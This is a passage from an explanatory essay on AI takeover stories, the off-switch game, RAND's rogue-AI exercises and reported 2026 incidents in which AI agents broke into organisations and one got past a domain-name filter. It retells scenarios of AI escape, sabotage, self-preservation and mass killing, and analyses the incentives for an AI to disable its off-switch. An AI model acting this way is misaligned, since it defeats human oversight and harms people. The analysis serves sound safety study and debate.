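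Scully puts the disc with the virus into the machine, and the AI lets Mulder go. But Esther stays behind to upload her own mind, and the satellite destroys the trailer with the computer and her body inside. A rude message that sounds like her later appears on a friend's computer. The characters don't know how many other computers there were, and the last scene shows a similar trailer in Nebraska.

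### Turing and Wiener on switching off

The British mathematician Alan Turing mentioned switching off intelligent machines in a 1951 BBC radio talk. He said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. People might keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he thought humans would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He considered the danger remote, though close enough to cause anxiety. He didn't discuss whether a machine might prevent someone from turning off the power, or how people would know when to do it.

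By 1960, a program that played draughts had learned to beat the man who wrote it. That year, Norbert Wiener argued in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science*, that people can lose control of a machine even if they understand in principle how it works, because they are slow. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even if the brakes work. If a machine acts so fast that nobody can step in before it has finished, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want.

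The break-in at Hugging Face is a fair example of what worried him. The agents carried out the worst part of it in under 13 hours, partly over a weekend. OpenAI could have stopped them at any moment, but it didn't know they were there.

### The off-switch game

Turing and Wiener left open whether a machine could have a reason of its own to leave the switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that it could, using a simple model with one person and one robot. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and has three choices: act at once, which includes disabling the switch; switch itself off; or tell the person what it proposes and wait for them to allow the action or press the switch.

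Suppose the robot estimates that the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20, and that being off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, if the person always judges correctly.

The robot does better by waiting, because the person will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The difference of 4 is the expected loss that the person prevents, 0.2 × 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result. If *U* is the value of the action and the person judges correctly, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

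Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }.

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting at once. In the example they are 8 and 4, so Δ is 4. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad.

Unlike the robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, this one treats a press of the switch as evidence that the action would have been bad. It would still protect itself against a random power cut. If lightning stopped it half the time, regardless of the action's value, the expected value would be 2 instead of 4, so it would do better to act before the storm.

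The result holds only if the robot really aims at the person's good, is unsure what that requires, and assigns reasonable probabilities. The person must also understand the proposal well enough to judge it, and there must be time to wait for an answer.

People often judge badly. If the person in the example makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, while acting at once is still worth 4.

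| How often the person is wrong | Value of waiting | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | Wait |
| 10% | 6.8 | Wait |
| 25% | 5 | Wait |
| 40% | 3.2 | Act at once |

If the robot thinks its action is good with probability 0.8, it stops deferring once the person is wrong more than a third of the time. If that probability is 0.99, it ignores anyone who is wrong more than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch the car off. But a superintelligent machine might consider all of us as unreliable as the toddler, and it would have the same reason to ignore us whether it was right or overconfident.

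In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), chance sets the value of the robot's action. The person knows this value, but the robot can only estimate it, and it acts on that estimate however wrong it is. If its developers have accidentally made it sure of something false, it will disable the switch while trying to help. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the same point about a robot that is too certain of what an irrational person wants.

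Learning can also weaken the incentive. According to *The Veto Variable*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted that a robot with another way of getting the same information might disable the switch, get the information, and then decide. In a later paper, members of the same group found that a robot that understands well what a fallible person wants can serve that person better by sometimes disobeying. But a robot with a poor understanding might disobey just as confidently.

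The off-switch game describes a machine that would be safer to build because it treats an order to stop as evidence about what people want. The biggest limitation is that developers don't build today's AI agents this way, and nobody can be sure that an agent will treat the order as evidence. In Palisade Research's shutdown tests, some models plainly didn't. An agent that regards its goal as settled learns nothing from an order to stop, so it treats anyone who tries to switch it off as an obstacle, as Skynet does in *Terminator 2*. The off-switch game doesn't offer a way to stop a machine that already resists.

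### Rehearsals for a rogue AI

RAND, an American research institution that advises governments, has studied what officials could do if such a machine had already spread. In an exercise it ran four times, players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president on a global cyberattack. At first they didn't know who was responsible. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's computers and damaging economies and armed forces, for no known reason.

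In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that the players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. The players favoured incompatible responses to China, terrorists and a rogue AI, so they badly needed to identify the attacker before acting. Many thought that if the attacker was an AI, it had already spread so far that an effective response might be almost impossible. The players wanted faster analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan in place before any crisis. Acting against the wrong country could start a war, which is a reason to hesitate even though similar delays make officials in films seem foolish.

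A companion study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), considers three measures the United States might take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. Vermeer assumes the worst case, an AI that has spread around the world, threatens humanity and can survive without people to maintain it, which no existing AI can do. He leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks these would often be better when people know the target.

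The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. At full strength, the pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth, and data centres are often built in a fairly similar way. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 of them, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The pulses might wreck power grids while leaving the AI's computers intact. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate.

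Shutting down the internet sounds less violent, but Vermeer finds no single place to do it. He examines three methods.

- *Routing.* Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and they would all have to act together.
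- *Names.* The domain name system turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the more practical target. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
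- *Cables and exchanges.* More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, including planned ones, carry traffic between networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

These methods would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to work together, but they wouldn't remove it from the computers it already occupied. People would have to hunt for those copies without the internet, which hospitals, banks, traffic control and the armed forces also rely on. The technician in Leinster's 1946 story raises much the same objection to shutting down the network.

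The remaining option is to use other software against the AI. One kind of program, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself everywhere and use up the computing power the AI needed. Another kind would hunt down the AI's copies and delete them. A tightly controlled hunter might be too restricted to win, but a freer one might become the next rogue AI. The hunter would have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power a little at a time.

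Vermeer thinks the software tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though nobody has built them. The films take a similar approach, since Hunt's team and Gelman both rely on a specially written program. But Vermeer doesn't expect any of the three options to be reliable, and he concludes that governments should plan together in advance and, above all, prevent such a crisis.

### What people did in 2026

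OpenAI's staff found the agents' first message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test go on, which is almost exactly how the first step happens in the stories. Like most characters in the opening chapters, the staff saw an unusual fault with an apparently harmless cause and had no reason to expect a break-in.

Companies took anywhere from days to months to tell the public. Hugging Face disclosed the attack after three days. In a separate set of incidents, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest at least three months later. OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press.

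A long gap can mean that nobody noticed, that staff were still investigating, or that managers preferred to wait, and outsiders often can't tell which. In the Hugging Face case, investigators had OpenAI's internal records and could date the early warnings. Those records show no sign of anything like Denlinger's secret. Officials in the films hide the Entity because they want to use it, while OpenAI mostly failed to connect facts that different people already had.

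Once they understood the problem, both companies stopped some of their work. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on domain names and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported this sequence from OpenAI's account, while the Associated Press connected the pause with the government websites. The incident illustrates Vermeer's doubt about the domain name system on a small scale, since blocking names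 didn't contain the agent. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These shutdowns worked because the models were running on computers the companies controlled. Even so, OpenAI needed nine days to find the last running version of the model family behind the Hugging Face attack. The companies lost time and presumably money, but the pauses didn't cut off anyone's electricity, and no government had to order them.

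A company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. By December, AISI was reporting tests of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with tools and without its safeguards against misuse, so OpenAI had evidently lifted at least part of the pause.

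## Scenarios written as forecasts and warnings

Some people who worry about real AI have written takeover stories to make an argument and to get readers to ask whether something similar could happen. Four are especially well known. One opens *Life 3.0* (2017), a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. The others are Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), the online scenario *AI 2027* (2025) by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, and the middle chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

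### Four stories

In Tegmark's tale, the Omega Team, a secret group inside a large technology company, builds an AI called Prometheus that specialises in designing better AI. Prometheus redesigns itself several times on its first day. The team keeps it on computers with no internet connection because they fear it will escape. Prometheus first earns money from small online jobs, then makes films and television series, and later supplies inventions to front companies. With the profits, the team buys news channels, wins the public's trust and backs politicians. Eventually the team controls an alliance that governs the world.

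Prometheus obeys throughout, so its own aims hardly matter. A handful of people stay in control, so this isn't strictly an AI takeover. The public doesn't resist because it doesn't know what is happening, and it mostly likes the results. Budrys's *Michaelmas* has a similar arrangement. Later in the book, Tegmark considers how Prometheus might escape. In one version, it wins over a grieving team member by imitating his dead wife.

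Gwern's story takes place over about a week. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a training run because a reviewer has asked for error bars on his paper. He keeps the run small enough to avoid a reporting requirement, then goes out drinking. The AI, HQU, learns by earning rewards on many different tasks. At about three in the morning it acquires the concept of being an agent in a world. It then reads an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy and imagines Clippy seizing the computers that set its reward.

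HQU estimates that there is perhaps a 0.001% chance that it is Clippy, and even this small chance changes its behaviour because the reward for taking over would be so large. If that reward were a million times what HQU normally earns, a 0.001% chance of getting it would be worth ten times the normal reward.

HQU escapes through a badly written website, steals cryptocurrency, rents computers and uses a flaw in Linux to take over about a billion devices. A government AI realizes something is badly wrong and tells its supervisors to push the big red button. They run it again to check, and Clippy disables it with hijacked drones. When people finally shut down large parts of the internet, law-abiding companies go offline but Clippy keeps running. It eventually has microscopic machines that can consume people.

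*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, over several years as it trains a series of models to speed up its own research. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are running in its data centres at about 50 times human thinking speed. The training rewarded success at hard tasks but could reward honesty only where someone could check it. As a result, Agent-4 wants to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and stay in operation. It doesn't try to escape. OpenBrain already trusts it with the company's cybersecurity and with designing the next model, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself.

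Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives then decides whether to stop, and the scenario splits into two endings, which Lifland describes in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In one ending, the committee continues the race against China. The two countries later agree to put a jointly designed AI in charge, without knowing that both sides' AIs are misaligned. Robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other ending, the company slows down and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

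In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and sets it to work overnight on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Sable reasons mostly in a form its makers can't read. Training has left it with odd preferences that nobody chose, and it concludes it could satisfy them better if it were free. It copies itself out of the company, pays for hidden computing power with stolen money, and works through people who mostly don't know who they are working for.

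Then Sable releases an engineered virus that gives huge numbers of people cancer. The survivors give AI more and more computing power to design treatments, and they build robots to replace the missing workers. Once Sable no longer needs people, everyone dies. Hardly anyone resists because so few people ever suspect that Sable exists.

### Deliberate training in place of an accidental awakening

In Clarke's story, and in one of the possibilities Vinge listed in 1993, a network becomes a mind although nobody was trying to build one. In the four newer stories, companies deliberately train the AIs and want them to be as capable as possible. In three of these, an AI takes over, and it has goals that nobody intended it to have.

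Gwern's story is the closest to the older ones. HQU develops a sense of self in the middle of the night, while nobody is watching, and Gwern writes, "HQU now has an I." The timing is also the weakest part of the plot. Far larger models exist in the same world, so it is odd that none of them developed a sense of self first. Gwern's explanation is that HQU had an unusual training set-up and a bit of luck.

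The three AIs seize power as an instrumental goal, because it would help them get something else, rather than out of the hatred or fear found in earlier stories. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 don't care whether they survive, since OpenBrain shuts copies down all the time, but the collective tries to preserve itself and expand.

The newer stories are also more precise about where the AI is. HQU has to move 50 terabytes to escape, which would take more than four and a half days over a one-gigabit link but only a little over an hour at 100 gigabits. Gwern has the data leave a large company where 50 terabytes is no longer considered much, about the only kind of place where the escape could happen in one night. In *AI 2027*, the model that leaves the building is an earlier one, Agent-2, which Chinese spies steal. About 25 servers each leak roughly 100 gigabytes at under a gigabyte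 per second, which takes a couple of minutes per server.

Two of the stories account for an AI's dependence on people for electricity and repairs. Sable keeps people alive until robots can replace them. Lifland says the AIs in *AI 2027* are in no hurry and wait until they can almost certainly survive on their own. Gwern avoids the problem by using microscopic machines, which are much more speculative than robots.

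These stories keep much of the older plot. Each has a single named AI that works in secret for as long as it can. The warnings come in time, but the people in charge want to check them or can't accept the consequences of acting on them. The supervisors in Gwern's story rerun the government AI for the same reason that sensible people in the older stories look for an ordinary fault.

### Accounts with no moment of seizure

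Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a less dramatic failure in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". Machine learning is good at pursuing whatever people can measure. It can reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime, and raise a company's reported profits more easily than its real value. As AI takes over more decisions, the measurements keep improving while the things people care about slowly get worse. People complain, but fewer and fewer understand the systems well enough to correct them.

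The second half of Christiano's essay is closer to the older stories. Training might by chance produce systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as doing so helped them gain it. During a war or a natural disaster, many of them might fail together, leaving people unable to recover. The collapse could be sudden even if no single machine had planned it.

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power even if no AI wants it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they couldn't run without human participation. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep them reasonably content. That reason weakens if AI does most of the work and taxes on AI companies bring in most of the money. These systems also affect one another. For example, companies that no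 longer need workers can lobby governments that no longer need voters' taxes.

The answers to the five questions are unusual here. The AI arises from thousands of ordinary business decisions, and it exists everywhere. People give it control because those who don't will lose to competitors. It may have no motive beyond doing its jobs, and nobody can identify when people should have responded. The most similar older story is Forster's "The Machine Stops".

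One objection is that if the AIs still obey, their owners can tell them to stop. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that an owner who does so alone loses money, and a country that does so alone loses power, so everyone would have to stop together. This reply is weaker if governments can cooperate well. Countries have acted together against some dangerous things, such as the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but those gases were worth far less than AI is likely to be.

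*AI 2027* contains much of this gradual process. In the ending where the race continues, people still have formal authority to approve decisions by 2030, but little real power. The bioweapon comes after that. Lifland considers the outcome overdetermined by then, meaning it would have happened some other way without the bioweapon.

### Does detail make a forecast better or worse?

A story has to be specific, and each specific event makes the whole story less likely. Suppose a takeover requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader may find every step likely and so expect the ending, even though the full sequence probably won't happen.

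People easily make the mistake of judging a detailed scenario more likely than one of the events in it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high because the invasion gave them a reason for the break, even though a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

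*AI 2027* deliberately takes the same risk. Lifland says that his team wanted to reach a wide audience, and that a scenario feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, was uneasy about the effect. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he called the scenario undeniably vivid and compared some of its flourishes to a thriller.

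The usual reply is that each scenario is an example of a wider range of possible paths. The team presents *AI 2027* as one of many possible futures, and Lifland recalls putting the chance that AIs would have the particular goals described in it at "maybe 10% or 20%". Yudkowsky and Soares likewise don't expect events to follow Sable's story. They compare the situation to a game against a strong chess program, where you can't predict its moves but can predict that you will lose.

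Suppose that whenever one of the five steps fails, there is a 50% chance that something else does the same job. Each step's chance then rises from 80% to 90%, and the chance of reaching the ending by some route is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Whether HQU steals cryptocurrency or Sable spreads cancer matters little, because another crime could serve the same purpose.

But all three stories about an AI takeover require the same two steps. Training has to give the AI goals its makers didn't want, and the makers have to fail to correct this in time. If the chance of both happening is 50%, the chance of a takeover can't exceed 50%, however many routes there are afterwards. So it makes more sense to argue about these steps than about the bioweapon. Yudkowsky and Soares think both are close to certain, and that belief supports the title of their book more than anything in Sable's story does.

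Each added condition makes a detailed happy ending less likely too. For the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the committee has to vote to slow down, the safer method has to work within a few months, and an agreement with China has to hold. Lifland says the team tried to write a good ending that would still work if alignment needed much longer, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. Their difficulty reflects how tight they think the race is. A writer who expected more cooperation between governments would presumably have had less trouble.

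A scenario made only of likely events would also mislead. Lifland supposes a 3% chance each month that something extremely strange happens. In any one month the best guess is that nothing strange will happen, so a writer who always follows the best guess will never include a strange event. Over two years, though, the chance of at least one is 52%. He thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few strange events, but admits that any particular one would have been easy for critics to attack.

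Whether these weaknesses matter depends on what the story is for. Gwern's modest stated aim was to stretch readers' imaginations by showing a fast takeover that used only the kinds of neural network and scaling effects already known in 2022. Governments similarly use scenarios to prepare for wars and epidemics. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote one about a company that loses control of an AI it uses for research. They aimed for "plausibility", not "certainty".

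In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, some employees are worried about the new system but don't know whom in the government to tell. The researchers recommend regular interviews with staff at AI companies and a hotline answered by trained people. Both would be useful in many other emergencies, so the advice doesn't depend on the scenario being accurate. This makes it much stronger than a recommendation that makes sense only if Chinese spies steal one particular model in February 2027.

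The *AI 2027* team said its goal was predictive accuracy, a harder standard to meet. It held about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and got comments from more than 100 people. It argued that concrete predictions let everyone check later who was right. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a rougher scenario in 2021, in which he foresaw American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The team says the 2021 scenario also got many things wrong.

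### How *AI 2027* has fared

AI Futures Project published its first full grading of AI 2027 in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the scenario again in August. The table combines results from both.

| Subject | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
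| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's distance behind the best US models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months on one index, probably more |
| China merges its AI projects | Begins in mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

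In February the authors estimated progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, 12 months of events in the scenario take about 18 months. They got this figure by averaging across whole categories, such as revenue or computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, and the authors didn't want one subject to count for nearly half.

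One of the measures shows how uncertain such a figure can be. METR estimates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete reliably, measured by how long they take humans. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original forecasting model, counting only runs that matched the scenario's dates. But it was only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve published with the scenario, because that curve contained an error.

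By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. The authors calculated that if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would be able to take over a leading company's coding in mid-2027. They judged their prediction about China to be wrong. Their largest error was about public concern. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier.

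Revenue has done better than most of the predictions. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

When they published, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but they thought later years were more likely in total. One of them, commenting on *My AI predictions for 2027*, called the scenario roughly his "80th percentile aggressiveness prediction", meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that progress would be slower. Actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace therefore fits his forecast quite well and counts against anyone who expected very little to happen.

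The authors' forecasts have also moved both later and earlier. After Kokotajlo moved his dates later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AI as capable as people wasn't coming in 2027, and that even Kokotajlo now thought it would probably not arrive this decade. But AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A feed of the project's posts lists another update, dated 10 November 2026, whose title says the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "After All".

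Changes this large within about a year suggest that nobody should rely heavily on any one date. Since August, the forecasts have also been explicitly about how fast AI could advance if technology were the only constraint. This is a reasonable thing to forecast, but it makes the forecasts harder to test when companies have paused some of their work.

The grading mostly covers money, computing power and test scores. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade the claims about alignment in the same way until something goes badly wrong. That is a serious gap, because the takeover depends on those claims, and accurate revenue forecasts would not show that the scenario is right about Agent-4's goals.

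The break-in at Hugging Face offers a little evidence on that part. Some of OpenAI's agents put the group ahead of their own runs, much as the copies of Agent-4 do. They also put passing a test ahead of staying within its limits, which is roughly how goals go wrong in the scenario. But Agent-4 plans months ahead and takes care to seem trustworthy, and OpenAI's agents did little of either.

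## Effects on readers, officials and AI models

The *AI 2027* team hoped to influence people who make decisions about AI. Clarke and most of the earlier writers did not, but a few takeover stories still reached people with power over real computers. The best-known cases involve the inventor of the Web and two American presidents. Ronald Reagan's is the only case with good evidence that a story changed what somebody did.

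### Berners-Lee, Reagan and Biden

Tim Berners-Lee read Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" as a teenager. In Time's profile *Tim Berners-Lee*, he remembers it as a story about "crossing the critical threshold of number of neurons", when people have connected enough computers for the whole system to start thinking. Clarke's network consists of telephone exchanges, which Berners-Lee had apparently replaced with computers in his memory. He warned against thinking of the Web as truly alive or as a literal global brain, but expected it to have emergent properties that would transform society.

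This shows that the story stayed with him, but not that it led to the Web. The profile gives a more practical origin. In 1980 Berners-Lee had a six-month job at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and had trouble finding his way around its information system. As a substitute for his memory, he wrote a program called Enquire, in which clicking on a word led to another document. He would presumably have needed such a program even if he had never read Clarke.

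In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and starts a simulated nuclear war, which the machine tries to fight with real missiles. President Reagan watched the film at Camp David the day after it opened. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war, Reagan described the plot a few days later to a meeting of officials and members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. A week later Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security, NSDD-145, which gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting government systems.

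In Kaplan's account, the film led Reagan to ask a question, and the answer led him to sign the policy, but the film wasn't the only cause. Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, had been warning since 1967 that computers with remote access were insecure. His warnings had mostly reached other experts, but the screenwriters consulted him, and in effect the film carried his warning to the president. A group of young hackers from Milwaukee also made national news in the summer of 1983, so the government might well have acted without Reagan's question.

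The directive dealt with intruders but not with the other half of the plot, in which a computer mistakes a game for a war.

The evidence about President Biden is weaker. When he signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that the two of them had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Reed said if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. He also mentioned fake images of the president and software that imitates voices. The White House had met the heads of the leading AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film opened, so work on AI policy was already under way. The film may have made the subject more vivid for Biden, but nothing in Reed's account suggests the order would have been different without it.

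### Surveys and experiments

In "Scary Robots" (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal presented 1,078 people in Britain with eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, AI making life easier and AI extending life, aroused more excitement than concern. The narrative of AI becoming too powerful was among the best known, behind only those about automation. A quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots. The survey did not measure where people had first encountered the narratives.

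Two American surveys address influence more directly. Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Lee (2017) found that about 26% of a sample of 1,541 adults were afraid or very afraid of autonomous robots and AI, and that this fear was related to exposure to science fiction. Karim Nader and colleagues (2022) found that people who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically were more likely to imagine AI as a romantic partner or an apocalyptic robot than as a surveillance tool or a threat to jobs.

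Neither result shows that films changed anyone's mind, because people who already fear machines may choose to watch more films about them or be more inclined to call the films realistic.

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young combined a survey with an experiment in a study published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018. They explain in an article for Good Authority, a political science site, that they chose the debate over banning autonomous weapons because both campaigners and journalists use images from films in it. The study found that people who had seen more films with frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Reminding respondents of popular culture before asking for their opinion strengthened this link among heavy viewers. The researchers controlled who got the reminder but not which films people had seen, so the study provides stronger evidence about the effect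 of the reminder than about the effect of the films.

In another survey experiment, Carpenter found that support for a ban campaign was about the same whether the question named the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or described a campaign against fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are frightening. The term did seem to affect how much the media covered the campaign. For a separate study, *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events. Interviews and observations can show how campaigners use science fiction, but not how much support they would have had without it.

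Experiments that assign people a story at random are better at showing cause. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris had some participants watch scenes from dystopian films such as *The Hunger Games*, while others watched something else or nothing. Over three experiments, those who watched the dystopian scenes were about 8 percentage points more likely to say that radical action such as armed rebellion could be justified, but they did not trust politics any less than the others. The films are about cruel governments, so the results may not apply to stories about AI.

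Fiction can also make machines less alarming. In a small field experiment in Austria by Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015), people who read a short science fiction story before meeting a humanlike robot found the robot less eerie than other participants did.

The largest recent experiments used news instead of fiction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about extinction and other catastrophes made readers more worried about those dangers but not less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the common complaint that takeover stories distract people from nearer problems, at least right after they read a headline.

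None of these experiments showed people a film about an AI takeover and then asked their opinion of AI months later. The existing evidence suggests that a story can shift attitudes modestly and briefly, in a direction that depends on the story. That is far from enough to show that *The Terminator* made the public afraid of AI.

### Fictional evidence

In a 2007 essay on what he called generalisation from fictional evidence, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people discuss *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though the films were past cases that an AI expert ought to explain. Screenwriters made those events up and chose them because they were exciting. People know this, but a film can still set the starting point of a discussion. Someone who asks whether AI will be like Skynet and hears "probably not" may go on to think about slightly milder versions of Skynet, when the most likely dangers might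 have nothing in common with it.

Nick Bostrom described a related error in 2002 and called it the "good-story bias". If films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we should expect to overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and nothing takes its place. Such a film would have no hero or third act. Good-story bias can also make people too relaxed. Viewers who have seen many last-minute rescues, such as Ethan Hunt reaching the submarine in time, may come to feel that there will always be time to prevent a disaster.

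Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern machine learning, objected that the *Terminator* films don't fit how people build AI systems now or are likely to build them in the foreseeable future. He was objecting to the mechanism, and he was right that no current system works like Skynet. That objection was compatible with his signing a public statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Dismissing a danger because the best-known film about it is silly is also reasoning from fictional evidence.

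The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a centre at Cambridge that studies threats to human survival, defended the *Terminator* films, arguing that science fiction widens our sense of what is possible. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* also uses the killer robots in *Terminator* to argue that the genre helps people cope with real technology.

This defence is compatible with Yudkowsky's complaint, because a story can be a good reason to ask a question even if it is a very bad reason to believe a particular answer. After watching *WarGames*, Reagan sensibly asked a general whether it could happen and waited a week for the reply. If he had signed an order the morning after the film, he would have been treating fiction as evidence, even if the order had turned out to be a good one.

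### How stories become training data

Language models also learn from these stories. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text collected mostly from the internet, along with books. This text includes fiction, plot summaries, reviews, fan discussions and jokes about Skynet. From it, the model learns, among many other things, what computers in stories tend to do when somebody is about to switch them off. A later stage, called post-training, trains the model to follow instructions.

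*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) finds that training on fiction had a significant effect on the text produced by BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, particularly on how it creates characters. Google trained BERT on about 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 800 million words of self-published novels, so roughly a quarter of its training text was fiction. BERT fills in missing words rather than holding conversations, but modern chatbots also produce a kind of character, the polite assistant that answers the user.

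If most stories about AI describe it as treacherous, a model trained on them might learn to behave treacherously when it plays an AI. The researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025. A test Anthropic published the same year soon became the best-known example of what it might look like.

### The blackmail tests

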